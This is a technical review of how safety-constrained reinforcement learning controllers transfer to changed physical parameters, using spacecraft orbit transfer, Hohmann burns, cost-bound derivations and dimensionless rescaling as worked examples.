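# Transferring safe learned control policies to changed physical parameters, with spacecraft orbit transfer as the main case

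## Learned controllers, safety limits and orbit transfer

A controller turns measurements of a physical system into commands for its actuators. Engineers have usually derived controllers from equations of motion, but a growing number of research groups now train neural networks instead, running them through many simulated episodes and adjusting them to raise a numerical score. This method is called reinforcement learning, and the trained network is a learned control policy. Training fits the policy to the physical parameters in its simulator, such as a planet's gravity and a vehicle's mass, and any evidence that the policy stays within safety limits applies only to those values. Safe transfer means using the policy where the values differ without breaking the limits.

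Nobody trains a spacecraft control policy by trial and error in orbit, so its first flight is a transfer from simulation to real conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 application papers and found three with tests in orbit, which describe only two separate demonstrations. One pointed a small satellite, the other moved a free-flying robot at the International Space Station, and neither changed an orbit. The review placed 131 of the papers in a category for simplified or unspecified simulation and similar cases. Orbit transfer, which moves a spacecraft from one orbit to another, is convenient for studying how safe policies transfer to changed physical parameters, because a short equation with a few parameters describes most of the physics.

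### Policies, rewards and costs

At each time step, the policy π maps the system's state s to an action a, and the system moves to a new state s′. In the minimal version that Lu and colleagues give for orbital guidance, the state consists of position, velocity and mass, and the action is the thrust vector. The dynamics are the rule that produces the next state from the current state and action. They are usually written as a probability, P(s′ | s, a), because noise can make several next states possible. The policy can be a small neural network. Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025), in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, about 2,500 adjustable numbers, to steer spacecraft between planets and down to small bodies.

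After each step, the simulator computes a reward r, a number the designer chose to reflect progress, such as propellant saved or distance closed to the target orbit. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]. E is an average over starting states and noise, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Safety limits have to enter separately. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward at every violation, but then a large enough gain in reward outweighs the penalty, and the outcome depends on how the designer scaled it. The alternative is to keep a second account. Each step incurs a cost c, which is positive when the system breaks a limit, and training has to keep the expected total within a budget d:

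maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

This model is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). For example, suppose γ is 1 and c is 1 on every step a spacecraft spends below its minimum altitude and 0 otherwise. Then the budget d is the highest average number of such steps per flight that the designer will tolerate.

### Three meanings of "safe"

A policy that meets the CMDP constraint is safe only on average. Lu and colleagues warn that individual trajectories may still exceed the budget. For example, two very different policies can satisfy a budget of one step below minimum altitude per flight. Under policy A, every flight spends exactly one step below the minimum. Under policy B, 99 flights in 100 stay above it, but the hundredth spends 100 steps below it and may lose the spacecraft. Both policies have an expected cost of 1, so both meet the constraint.

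A designer who wants to avoid any violation during a flight can bound the probability that one occurs. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the state to stay inside a safe set over the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Policy B meets this condition for δ = 0.01, and policy A fails it for every δ below 1. The two kinds of constraint are therefore not equivalent, as Mestres and colleagues stress, but limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of a violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state that the probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, because any flight with a violation contains at least one such step. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per flight thus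 guarantees a violation probability of at most 1%. This budget is conservative, since it also rules out policy B, which already meets the 1% target.

Discounting weakens that link. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, so a policy can meet a tight discounted budget and still break limits late in the flight. Orbit transfers are long and their final approach matters, so readers of any CMDP result should check the discount factor on the cost.

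The strictest meaning of safety is no violation at all. Wachi and colleagues formalize this as the cost staying under its threshold at every step with probability 1. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) explains why this is hard to guarantee in a stochastic environment. The cost at each step is a random variable that may be unbounded, and if it is, no policy can guarantee that it stays under the threshold. An absolute guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how large the disturbances can get. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) similarly ranks three levels of safety, from highest to lowest: guaranteed constraint satisfaction, satisfaction with probability p, and satisfaction that is only encouraged. The middle level is equivalent to the highest when p is 1.

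An expected cost is an average over infinitely many flights, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that experimenters can only estimate it from a finite number. The paper's theorem guarantees that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy selected during training keeps its *expected* cost within budget. Readers could easily mistake "with high probability" for a claim about individual flights.

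*Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez, 2026) is a recent example of treating safety as a statistic. It poses the docking of a small refuelling spacecraft as a CMDP with seventeen operational limits, including an approach corridor with a half-angle of 30 degrees and a maximum closing speed that depends on range. During training, the simulator cut episodes short with a probability that depended on the size of the violation, and this enforcement grew stricter over the first half. The paper compares the learned controller with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design that minimises a weighted sum of squared tracking errors and squared control effort.

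The LQR captured the target in every episode but broke limits on 33.1% of steps, because a quadratic cost cannot express limits of that kind. The learned policy had a third of the LQR's aggregate violation rate, but captured the target in only 78.7 ± 21.1% of episodes. If the two rates measure the same thing, the learned policy still breaks some limit on roughly one step in nine. It is safer than the LQR in terms of expected cost, but neither controller is safe in the strict sense of always staying within the limits. Arora and colleagues also deploy the network without a supervisory monitor that could catch a bad command, so it offers no protection beyond these averages.

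### Source and target dynamics

All of those figures are for one set of dynamics. Researchers call the parameters that determine the dynamics the context. *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith, 2025) defines it as variables that influence every transition and stay constant within an episode. For a spacecraft, the context might include the gravity of the central body, the launch mass and the maximum thrust. The current mass is part of the state because it falls as the engine burns propellant.

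A policy's source dynamics are the physics it was trained in, and its target dynamics are the physics it has to work in. Zero-shot transfer means applying the policy to the target with no further training. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term in this sense and motivates it by noting that training takes far more resources than trying a finished policy on a new task. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the general class of problems zero-shot policy transfer. Both works abbreviate "contextual Markov decision process" to CMDP, which safety researchers use for the unrelated "constrained Markov decision process". A contextual process need not contain any safety limit.

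The usual measure of transfer also leaves out cost. Charvet and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the return in the training context minus the return in the test context, which compares only reward. A policy can keep its return in a new context while its cost exceeds the limit, so a claim of safe transfer also requires measuring cost in the target dynamics.

Changed physics is also only one of the ways in which deployment can differ from training. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split a single step of interaction into five components, each of which can change on its own:

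- the initial-state distribution, such as the orbit in which the launcher leaves the spacecraft;
- the observation mechanism, which maps the true state to sensor readings;
- the policy implementation, meaning the way the hardware executes the network;
- the transition dynamics, P(s′ | s, a);
- the reward mechanism.

A noisier star tracker changes the observation mechanism but not the physics. Rounding the network's numbers to fit a flight processor can change the actions it outputs, even though its trained parameters and the spacecraft are unchanged. A heavier payload changes the transition dynamics, because the same thrust in the same state now produces less acceleration. How a weak thruster is classified depends on what "action" means. If it means the thrust delivered, the fault is in the implementation. If it means the thrust commanded, the loss of thrust changes the dynamics and can be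 included in the context alongside mass and gravity.

Wibowo and colleagues define a shift as a change in the rule that generates the data. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep producing new observations, but there is no shift until the rule changes. By the same reasoning, a spacecraft that grows lighter as it burns propellant has not undergone a shift, but one whose engine has lost a tenth of its thrust has. The timing of a change also matters. A different planet changes the dynamics between training and deployment, while an engine that degrades halfway through a transfer changes them during operation, and a policy may cope with only one of these changes.

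The taxonomy's practical lesson is that claims about a policy should cover only the kinds of change it was tested on. For example, tolerating a 20% error in mass is not evidence that a policy can tolerate a biased sensor. In published benchmarks and their own small gridworld experiments, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods varied with the component that changed, and no method was best throughout. None of the studies they selected for mapping tested a shift in sensing or in policy implementation.

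### Orbit transfer in brief

The motion of a spacecraft around a single body follows from Newton's law of gravitation plus whatever the engine adds. With position **r**, distance r from the centre of the body, thrust **T** and mass m, the equations are

d²**r**/dt² = −(μ/r³) **r** + **T**/m + **a**, and dm/dt = −|**T**| / (Isp g₀).

The gravitational parameter μ is the gravitational constant times the mass of the central body. The term **a** is the sum of all smaller accelerations, such as that from drag. Specific impulse, Isp, measures how much push an engine gets from its propellant, and g₀ is standard gravity, 9.81 m/s².

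On a circular orbit with the engine off, gravity provides all of the centripetal acceleration, so v²/r = μ/r² and the speed is v = √(μ/r). A spacecraft therefore moves more slowly on a higher orbit, and faster around a heavier body at the same radius. At 7,000 km from the centre of the Earth, the circular speed is about 7.5 km/s. At the same distance from the centre of Mars, whose μ is about nine times smaller, it is about 2.5 km/s.

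The classic way to move between two circular orbits in the same plane is the Hohmann transfer. A short burn along the direction of travel stretches the circle of radius r₁ into an ellipse whose far point touches the outer circle, at radius r₂. The spacecraft coasts half an orbit to that point, where another burn raises its speed to the local circular value. The changes in velocity, or delta-v, are

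Δv₁ = √(μ/r₁) · (√(2r₂/(r₁ + r₂)) − 1)

Δv₂ = √(μ/r₂) · (1 − √(2r₁/(r₁ + r₂))).

A transfer from an orbit 300 km above the Earth to geostationary orbit, at a radius of 42,164 km, requires burns of about 2.43 and 1.47 km/s, with a coast of a little over five hours between them. The total velocity change matters because it determines how much propellant the spacecraft needs. NASA's introduction to space flight explains that keeping propellant mass down makes a flight possible with existing launchers at an affordable price. A chemical engine with a specific impulse of 300 s would burn about 73% of the spacecraft's initial mass as propellant on this transfer.

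Electric engines use far less propellant but produce very little thrust, so they have to run for weeks or months. The Earth–Mars spacecraft in the tests by Holt and colleagues has half a newton of thrust for a mass of one tonne, which gives an acceleration of 0.0005 m/s². With that engine, the climb to geostationary orbit would be a slow spiral lasting more than three months. The spiral needs about 4.65 km/s of delta-v, more than the Hohmann route, but at a specific impulse of 2,000 s it would use only about 21% of the initial mass as propellant. Most learned policies for orbit transfer address this low-thrust problem because it requires a long series of steering decisions, while a Hohmann transfer needs only two burns.

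An orbit transfer must stay within several limits. Lu and colleagues' list for orbital guidance includes collision avoidance, exclusion regions, permitted deviation from the planned orbit, propellant budgets, and caps on the size and duration of thrust. Written as conditions on the state, a minimum altitude requires r to stay above r_min, a keep-out zone requires a minimum distance from another object, and the fuel limit requires m to stay above the mass of the empty spacecraft. Software can enforce the thrust cap directly by clipping the command. The altitude limit is harder to enforce because a burn at one point of an orbit changes the height of the opposite side, so a mistaken burn may not break the limit until half an orbit later.

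Any quantity in the equations of motion can differ between simulator and flight. Some differences are deliberate, as when an operator reuses a policy around another celestial body. The scenarios Holt and colleagues used to compare training methods show how much real contexts can differ, although their study was not designed to test transfer.

| Scenario | μ of central body (m³/s²) | Maximum thrust | Specific impulse | Initial mass |
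|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars, around the Sun | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 500 mN | 2,000 s | 1,000 kg |
| Landing on the asteroid Psyche | 1.53 × 10⁹ | 80 mN | 200 s | 353 kg |
| Landing on the comet 67P | 667 | 10.5 mN | 100 s | 100 kg |

The ratio of thrust acceleration to gravity matters more than any single column. At the start of the Earth–Mars transfer, the engine's maximum thrust is about 8% of the Sun's pull, so the spacecraft mostly follows its orbit and the engine changes it gradually. Near the comet, the engine's maximum thrust is stronger than gravity, so it can push the spacecraft directly where it should go.

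Other differences are errors in values the designer believed to be right. The equation treats the central body as a point, but the Earth bulges at the equator and small bodies can be very irregular, so the gravity model itself may be wrong. Drag at low altitude depends on the density of the upper atmosphere, which rises and falls with solar activity. Launch mass depends on the final propellant load, and thrust and specific impulse drift as an engine wears. Most of these errors are small compared with the ninefold drop in μ between the Earth and Mars, although atmospheric density can differ greatly from its forecast. But they come without warning, and the policy gets no new context unless something on board estimates it.

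## How changed dynamics make a safe policy unsafe

A trained policy is a fixed function. If the spacecraft is heavier than planned, or orbits a different planet, the network still maps each state to the same command, but that command now has a different effect. Each step ends in a slightly wrong state, and the errors build up until the spacecraft reaches states that never came up in training. It may break a safety limit along the way.

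### From one wrong step to a broken limit

If an engine delivers 5% more thrust than the simulator assumed, the spacecraft gains 5% more speed on every full-thrust step than it did in training, from the same state and with the same command. Wibowo and colleagues would classify the changed dynamics as the source of the shift, and the altered trajectories and costs as its observed effects. An operator usually sees only the effects, and Wibowo and colleagues regard inferring an unknown source from them as an open problem.

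The error in a single step is small, but the next step starts from the wrong place. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far apart two systems can drift when both receive the same sequence of actions. Suppose that one step from the same state leaves them at most Δ apart. Suppose also that, in at least one of them, a step never multiplies the distance between two states by more than K. After n steps the gap is at most

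Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

With K = 0.9, the gap never exceeds 10Δ because earlier errors shrink at every step. With K = 1, it can grow to nΔ after n steps, and with K = 1.01, it can reach about 14,000Δ after 500 steps. These are worst-case values, but Asadi and colleagues show that deterministic linear systems can reach them.

In orbit, errors grow even with the engine off. A spacecraft on a near-circular orbit 10 km too high takes slightly longer to go round, so it falls about 94 km further behind its planned position with every revolution.

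As the gap widens, the policy receives inputs unlike those in its training data. A network returns a command for any input, but training only tunes its output around the states that simulated flights passed through. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and a bad command can push the spacecraft even further from those states. If the planned path runs close to a safety limit, a small deviation can exceed that limit earlier, while every state still resembles the training data.

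### One burn, three outcomes

The first burn of a Hohmann transfer shows how large the effect can be. To raise the far point of a circular Earth orbit from a radius of 7,000 km to 42,164 km, a spacecraft must speed up by 2.34 km/s, from 7.55 to 9.88 km/s. Suppose a policy has learned to fire the engine for the fixed time that produces this speed increase.

If the thrust is 5% too strong, the burn adds 2.45 km/s. The final speed is only 1.2% too high, but the far point lands near 50,400 km, about 8,200 km beyond the target. The reason is visible in the formula for the semi-major axis a, which is half the length of the ellipse:

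1/a = 2/r₁ − v²/μ.

The two terms on the right partly cancel, so a 2.4% rise in v² cuts their difference by 14%, and the ellipse becomes much longer. If the thrust is 5% too weak, the far point falls short, at about 36,100 km. With an upper limit of, say, 45,000 km from the Earth's centre, the strong engine would violate the limit and the weak one would not.

Around Mars, the circular speed at 7,000 km is 2.47 km/s and the escape speed is 3.50 km/s. The same burn of 2.34 km/s raises the spacecraft's speed to 4.81 km/s, so it escapes Mars. A burn scaled to Mars's slower orbital speeds would be about 0.77 km/s. This example assumes that the policy commands the same burn as before. A real network would receive a speed of 2.47 km/s at a radius where its training data contained only speeds of about 7.5 km/s or more, so it would be extrapolating from the first step.

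### What feedback can and cannot correct

The fixed burn time makes the error in this example larger than it has to be. A policy reads the state at every step, so it could learn to stop the engine when the speed reaches 9.88 km/s. The strong engine would then finish about 5% sooner and the far point would be right, even if nobody had measured the thrust. In Asadi and colleagues' formula, good feedback lowers K. The same argument works for a deterministic policy if K describes the policy and the dynamics together, and a policy that steers neighbouring states towards each other brings K below 1.

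Around Mars, the new rule is no better than the old one, because its target speed of 9.88 km/s is wrong there. Feedback only removes deviations from a target, so it cannot correct a target derived from different physics.

Policies with full feedback can also fail after an ordinary parameter change. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, trained a policy to make the Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot with six joints, run as fast as possible. They then froze the policy and ran the robot for 200,000 steps before halving the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. Performance dropped drastically. The policy outputs joint torques, and torques tuned to the old damping no longer produced the intended movements. The same sequence of joint angles would still have worked, but when the team had the policy output target angles and added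 a fixed controller to convert them into torques, performance after the change was only slightly better. Performance recovered only with a controller that adjusted itself during the run.

A humanoid walking policy showed a similar loss, although it had trained on randomised parameters. At a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, its average speed fell from 0.42 to 0.17 m/s when joint damping and friction loss were at the top of their ranges, according to *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026).

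Both experiments measured performance but not safety cost. In *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the baseline policies, which were trained on a single set of dynamics, exceeded their safety cost budgets in all six simulated tasks with altered dynamics.

Even a policy with the right goal needs spare thrust to correct an error. If the fastest transfer already runs the engine at its maximum throughout, a 5% loss of thrust makes the spacecraft late whatever the policy commands. *ADAPT* (Harrison, Garg and colleagues, 2017) builds this requirement into its method. It runs the trained policy in the simulator to produce a reference trajectory, which a tracking controller then follows on the target system. *ADAPT* proves that the true path stays inside a tube around the reference if the mismatch in the dynamics is bounded and the tracking controller never saturates, meaning that it never needs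 more than the actuators can deliver. Where saturation is likely, *ADAPT* trains the policy on a restricted range of states and actions. This leaves the tracking controller some authority in reserve, but it prevents the policy from using the vehicle's full capability.

Corrections can also come too late. On the 7,000 km orbit around the Earth, an electric engine that accelerates the spacecraft at 0.0005 m/s² can change its velocity by about 1.5 m/s in half a revolution, which takes 49 minutes. That shifts the height of the opposite side of the orbit by at most about 5 km. If the navigation system detects at the high point that the low point will be 20 km below the minimum altitude, no command can prevent the violation.

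At that moment the spacecraft is still above the limit and has incurred no cost. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, which contains the states that satisfy all constraints now, from the feasible set, which contains the states from which the policy will keep satisfying them. The feasible set depends on the dynamics as well as the policy. A weaker engine can therefore shrink it while the safe set stays the same, and a monitor that checks only the current altitude will not detect the change.

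Some errors become practically irreversible. Just after the mistaken burn at Mars, the spacecraft would have to slow down by 1.31 km/s to return to a closed orbit. Less than eight hours later, at 100,000 km from the planet, it would have to slow down by 2.50 km/s, and the required change keeps rising towards 3.30 km/s. These figures ignore the Sun's gravity. Past some point the spacecraft doesn't have enough propellant left, so feedback can no longer correct the error.

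### Why cost is more fragile than reward

Training tends to bring a policy's cost right up to its limit, so even a small change in dynamics can push the cost over. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every optimal policy uses the entire cost budget when the constraint is active, meaning that a policy could earn more reward without the constraint. If a change in dynamics only lowers the return by 2%, that is usually tolerable, because return has no threshold.

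If an optimal policy left some of its budget unused, the designer could replace it on a small enough fraction of flights with a more rewarding policy that exceeds the budget. The average cost would still fit within the budget and the average reward would be higher, so the original policy would not have been optimal. For example, if flying lower saves propellant, the best policy will dip below the minimum altitude exactly as often as the budget allows. Any change in dynamics that makes the dips more frequent then breaks the constraint. Real training only approximates the optimum, so some policies do end up with a margin, but the objective does not reward them for it.

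In an example from As and colleagues, an arbitrarily small error in the simulator makes a safe policy exceed its cost budget. From a start state, the system moves either to a state that yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 on every later step, or to one that yields neither. In the simulator, the most rewarding action leads to the costly state with probability 0.5 + ε, and the budget exactly equals the resulting expected cost. In reality, the probability is 0.5 + 2ε. With a discount factor γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the budget is 50.49 and the real cost is 51.48. The real return is also higher than in the simulator, because the same state yields both reward and cost, so an engineer who checked only the return would conclude that the policy had transferred better than expected.

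Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that reinforcement learning inevitably finds and exploits small inaccuracies in a simulator, since a policy that benefits from one gets a higher score. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about a single transition that the policy learns to visit repeatedly. The same should apply to errors in cost. If the simulator underestimates a policy's cost, that policy can pursue more reward while appearing to stay within budget, so training will tend to prefer it.

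A planning experiment in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) compares errors in the dynamics with errors in the safety signal. When the planner received noisy or poorly extrapolated estimates of its distance to obstacles, it became overcautious and stopped short of the goal. When the distances were exact but its model of motion had an extreme speed error of 80%, it planned a safe arc but followed a path through the forbidden area. It reached the goal but broke constraints in three of five runs, a failure the paper calls false confidence.

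### How much can the cost rise?

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, observe that the decision to deploy a policy trained in simulation currently rests on unquantified judgement or on trials of a policy that may be unsafe. A bound on the rise in cost, computed beforehand, would be a better basis. The oldest such bound uses total variation to measure the difference between source and target dynamics. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

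Let P be the source dynamics and P* the target dynamics, and suppose that their next-state distributions differ by at most ε in total variation, for every state and action. Let V(s) and V*(s) be the expected discounted costs from state s when the same policy runs in each. Both equal the cost of the current step plus the discounted cost of what follows:

V(s) = c(s) + γ E_P[V(s′)]

V*(s) = c(s) + γ E_P*[V*(s′)].

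Subtracting the first from the second, and splitting the difference into two parts, gives

V*(s) − V(s) = γ E_P[V*(s′) − V(s′)] + γ (E_P*[V*(s′)] − E_P[V*(s′)]).

Call the largest gap over all states G. The first part is at most γG. For the second part, V* always lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is the highest cost of a single step. The averages of such a quantity under two distributions can differ by at most ε times its range, so this part is at most γ ε c_max/(1 − γ). Hence G ≤ γG + γ ε c_max/(1 − γ), which rearranges to

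G ≤ γ ε c_max / (1 − γ)².

This result is a form of the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states it with an extra factor of ½ because it uses a distance equal to twice the total variation.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and c_max = 1, the bound is 9.9. The highest possible discounted cost is 100, so a per-step difference of 0.001 could account for about a tenth of it. A policy with a budget of 1 could pass every test in simulation, and the bound would still allow its discounted cost in the target to be more than ten times that budget. Guaranteeing a rise of no more than 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.00001.

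The bound is slightly loose. Lobel and Parr point out that the recursion adds up the errors as if the total misplaced probability could exceed one. They instead track the overlap between the two state distributions, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound gives 9.0 for the same numbers, and they prove it is the tightest possible by constructing two systems that attain it. Their example concerns reward but carries over to cost. A spacecraft that stays in a safe state forever in the source has a one-in-a-thousand chance per step in the target of entering a state that violates a limit on every later step. This small chance of irreversible failure raises the expected cost from 0 to 9.0, the most the bound allows.

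### When the dynamics are deterministic

Total variation is useless for the basic equations of orbital motion. These contain no randomness, so each state and action has exactly one next state. If the source and target dynamics give different next states, the two distributions don't overlap and the total variation is 1, whether those states are a metre or a thousand kilometres apart. The simulation lemma then bounds the rise in cost only by 9,900, although the highest possible cost is 100.

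The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic systems, it is simply the distance between their next states. As and colleagues use it to bound the cost in the target. Their lemma averages over several simulators, but with a single one it reads

C* ≤ C + (γ L_C / (1 − γ)) · D.

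C and C* are the policy's expected costs in the source and the target. D is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the source simulator. The Lipschitz constant L_C is the largest change in expected future cost in the target per unit of distance between two states. The derivation resembles the one above, but it bounds the second part by a slope times a distance instead of a range times a probability.

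Averaging over visited states has the advantage of excluding mismatches in states the policy never visits. But As and colleagues acknowledge that neither L_C nor the true mismatch is known in advance, and estimating them requires data from the real system. Their training method replaces both with an approximation from simulation.

For a specified change of parameters, the mismatch is easier to calculate than L_C. If an engine meant to accelerate the spacecraft at 0.0005 m/s² is 5% too strong, an hour at full thrust adds an extra 0.09 m/s, which an engineer can calculate before launch. L_C is harder to calculate because it depends on everything that happens afterwards. One way to bound it is to apply the value bound of Asadi and colleagues to cost. If the cost of a single step changes by at most K_c per unit of distance, and γK is below 1, then L_C is at most K_c/(1 − γK). With γ = 0.99 and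 K = 1, a mismatch of Δ per step can raise the cost by at most 9,900 K_c Δ. If feedback reduces K to 0.9, this bound falls to about 908 K_c Δ. If γK reaches 1, this method gives no finite bound.

Many safety costs do not meet the first condition. A cost that is 1 below the minimum altitude and 0 above it jumps at the limit, so two spacecraft on either side of the limit differ in cost by 1 however close they are, and no finite K_c exists. Noise may smooth the jump in the *expected* future cost, but deterministic dynamics can preserve it. As and colleagues assume that the expected cost is Lipschitz continuous, although their own tests on a four-legged robot used a 0-or-1 cost for joint limits. Designers who want to use the bound would do better with a cost that grows gradually with the depth of the violation.

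The bound also depends on how one measures the distance between two states, which for a spacecraft include both position and velocity. At the end of the first burn around the Earth, a height error of 1 km moves the far point of the orbit by about 50 km, while an extra 1 km/s sends the spacecraft out of Earth orbit. A distance that adds kilometres to kilometres per second without scaling them gives these two errors equal weight.

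## Rescaling states and actions by physical units

Physical scaling means dividing states, actions and time by units taken from the orbit, so that a height error can be compared with a speed error. For the 7,000 km orbit around the Earth, the unit of length can be 7,000 km and the unit of speed can be the circular speed, 7.55 km/s. A height error of 1 km then becomes 0.00014, and a speed error of 1 km/s becomes 0.13. Scaling helps with transfer because the units can change with the planet. On a circular starting orbit, the policy receives a speed of exactly 1 whether the spacecraft is orbiting the Earth, Mars or another body.

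### How μ drops out of the equations

Take a reference length r₀, such as the radius of the starting orbit. Together with μ it fixes units of time, speed and acceleration:

T₀ = √(r₀³/μ), V₀ = r₀/T₀ = √(μ/r₀), A₀ = r₀/T₀² = μ/r₀².

V₀ is the circular speed at r₀, and A₀ is the gravitational acceleration there. A full revolution takes 2πT₀.

Now write **r** = r₀**r̃** and t = T₀t̃, where the tilde marks a pure number. Each time derivative brings in a factor 1/T₀, so the acceleration d²**r**/dt² becomes A₀ d²**r̃**/dt̃². The gravity term −μ**r**/r³ becomes −(μ/r₀²) **r̃**/r̃³, which is −A₀**r̃**/r̃³. Dividing the whole equation by A₀ gives

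d²**r̃**/dt̃² = −**r̃**/r̃³ + α**u**/m̃ + **a**/A₀, and dm̃/dt̃ = −(α/w)|**u**|.

Here **u** is the thrust as a fraction of its maximum, and m̃ is the mass as a fraction of the launch mass m₀. The gravity term no longer contains μ. The engine now enters through two pure numbers:

α = T_max r₀²/(m₀μ) and w = Isp g₀/V₀.

α is the engine's maximum acceleration at launch divided by local gravity, and w is its exhaust speed divided by the circular speed.

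The Hohmann burn from the previous section shows the benefit. Dividing the formula for Δv₁ by V₀ leaves

Δv₁/V₀ = √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)) − 1, with ρ = r₂/r₁.

For a transfer from 7,000 to 42,164 km, ρ is 6.02 and the burn is 0.310 times the circular speed around any central body. The burn is therefore 2.34 km/s at the Earth and 0.77 km/s at Mars. If the policy had output 0.310 and a few lines of code outside the network had multiplied it by the circular speed, the burn at Mars would have been correct. The unscaled policy instead put the spacecraft on an escape trajectory there.

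| Unit | Earth, r₀ = 7,000 km | Mars, r₀ = 7,000 km | Mars, r₀ = 3,727 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed V₀ | 7.55 km/s | 2.47 km/s | 3.39 km/s |
| Time T₀ | 928 s | 2,830 s | 1,099 s |
| Acceleration A₀ | 8.13 m/s² | 0.87 m/s² | 3.08 m/s² |
| One revolution | 97 min | 296 min | 115 min |

A 3,727 km orbit around Mars is the same size relative to the planet as a 7,000 km orbit around the Earth, so it is the fairer comparison below.

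Dimensionless units are routine in spacecraft work, but usually for another reason. Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for an Earth–Mars transfer with the Earth–Sun distance as the length unit and the circular speed there as the speed unit. The Sun's μ then equals 1, and the computation is better conditioned numerically. They also map each observation to the range from −1 to 1, using fixed bounds from simulated flights near the planned trajectory. Constants that stay the same after training only relabel the numbers. For transfer, the code has to recompute the units from the target's own μ and r₀. (Standardising inputs with the mean and spread of training data is a separate operation, since those numbers describe a data set and not the physics.)

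### When a policy transfers exactly

The general rule behind this derivation is the Buckingham π theorem of 1914. If a physical law relates n quantities that involve d independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time, it can usually be restated as a relation between n − d dimensionless groups. This is possible because a law of nature cannot depend on whether people measure in metres or miles. With three dimensions, we can choose three units freely, and a good choice makes three of the quantities equal to 1, so they drop out.

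The basic low-thrust problem has five context variables: μ, r₀, launch mass, maximum thrust and exhaust speed. Their units involve three dimensions (length, mass and time), so they reduce to two dimensionless groups, α and w.

Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, applied the theorem to controllers. Let f_a be the policy that solves a control problem in context a, and let context b have the same dimensionless groups. The policy that solves the problem in b is then

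f_b(x) = U_b U_a⁻¹ f_a(S_a S_b⁻¹ x).

S and U are diagonal matrices that hold the units of the states and actions in each context. The wrapper divides the state by the target's units and multiplies it by the source's, runs the old policy, and converts the resulting action from the source's units to the target's. The proof holds for any form of f_a, including a neural network, a lookup table or a discontinuous rule, provided that its inputs and outputs are physical quantities and that it does not depend on time. The context must cover the task as well as the machine, including the weights in the cost function and the actuator limits.

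Systems with equal groups are dynamically similar. If they are not similar, Girard's result gives no guarantee without further assumptions.

Girard checked the theorem on a pendulum that a motor with limited torque has to swing upright. The task has two dimensionless groups, the torque limit and a cost weight, each divided by mgl, the largest torque that gravity can exert on the pendulum. Girard computed optimal policies separately for three sets of three pendulums: a standard one, one twice as long and one twice as heavy. Both groups had the same values for all pendulums in a set. The dimensionless policies were the same within each set, apart from small errors from the computational grid. The same held for a simple model of cars of different sizes positioning themselves on a slippery road.

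Some dimensionless groups can stop affecting the optimal policy. When Girard's cost function penalised torque so heavily that the pendulum rarely reached maximum torque, raising the limit barely changed the optimal policy, so two pendulums in this regime only need equal cost weights. At the other extreme, the motor nearly always ran at full torque and only the limit mattered. A minimum-time low-thrust transfer is like this second case because its engine runs at full thrust throughout, so its α has to match.

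If the source and target are exactly similar, and the limits, starting states and noise also scale correctly, a policy's safety record transfers along with its performance. Every flight in the target then follows the same dimensionless path as some flight in the source and breaks the same limits at the same steps. The expected cost and the probability of a violation are therefore equal in both, however complicated the network is. But matching all of the dimensionless groups is difficult.

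### What has to match in orbit

The point-mass equations leave only α and w, but a real transfer has more groups, and each has to be equal in source and target:

- **Thrust acceleration over gravity**, α = T_max r₀²/(m₀μ).
- **Exhaust speed over orbital speed**, w, which determines how fast the spacecraft loses mass.
- **Flattening of the planet**, J₂(R/r₀)², where R is the planet's equatorial radius and J₂ measures its bulge.
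- **Drag**, ρ_air r₀C_D A/m₀, where ρ_air is the air density, A the frontal area and C_D the drag coefficient. μ cancels here, because drag grows with the square of orbital speed. The way density falls with height has to scale too.
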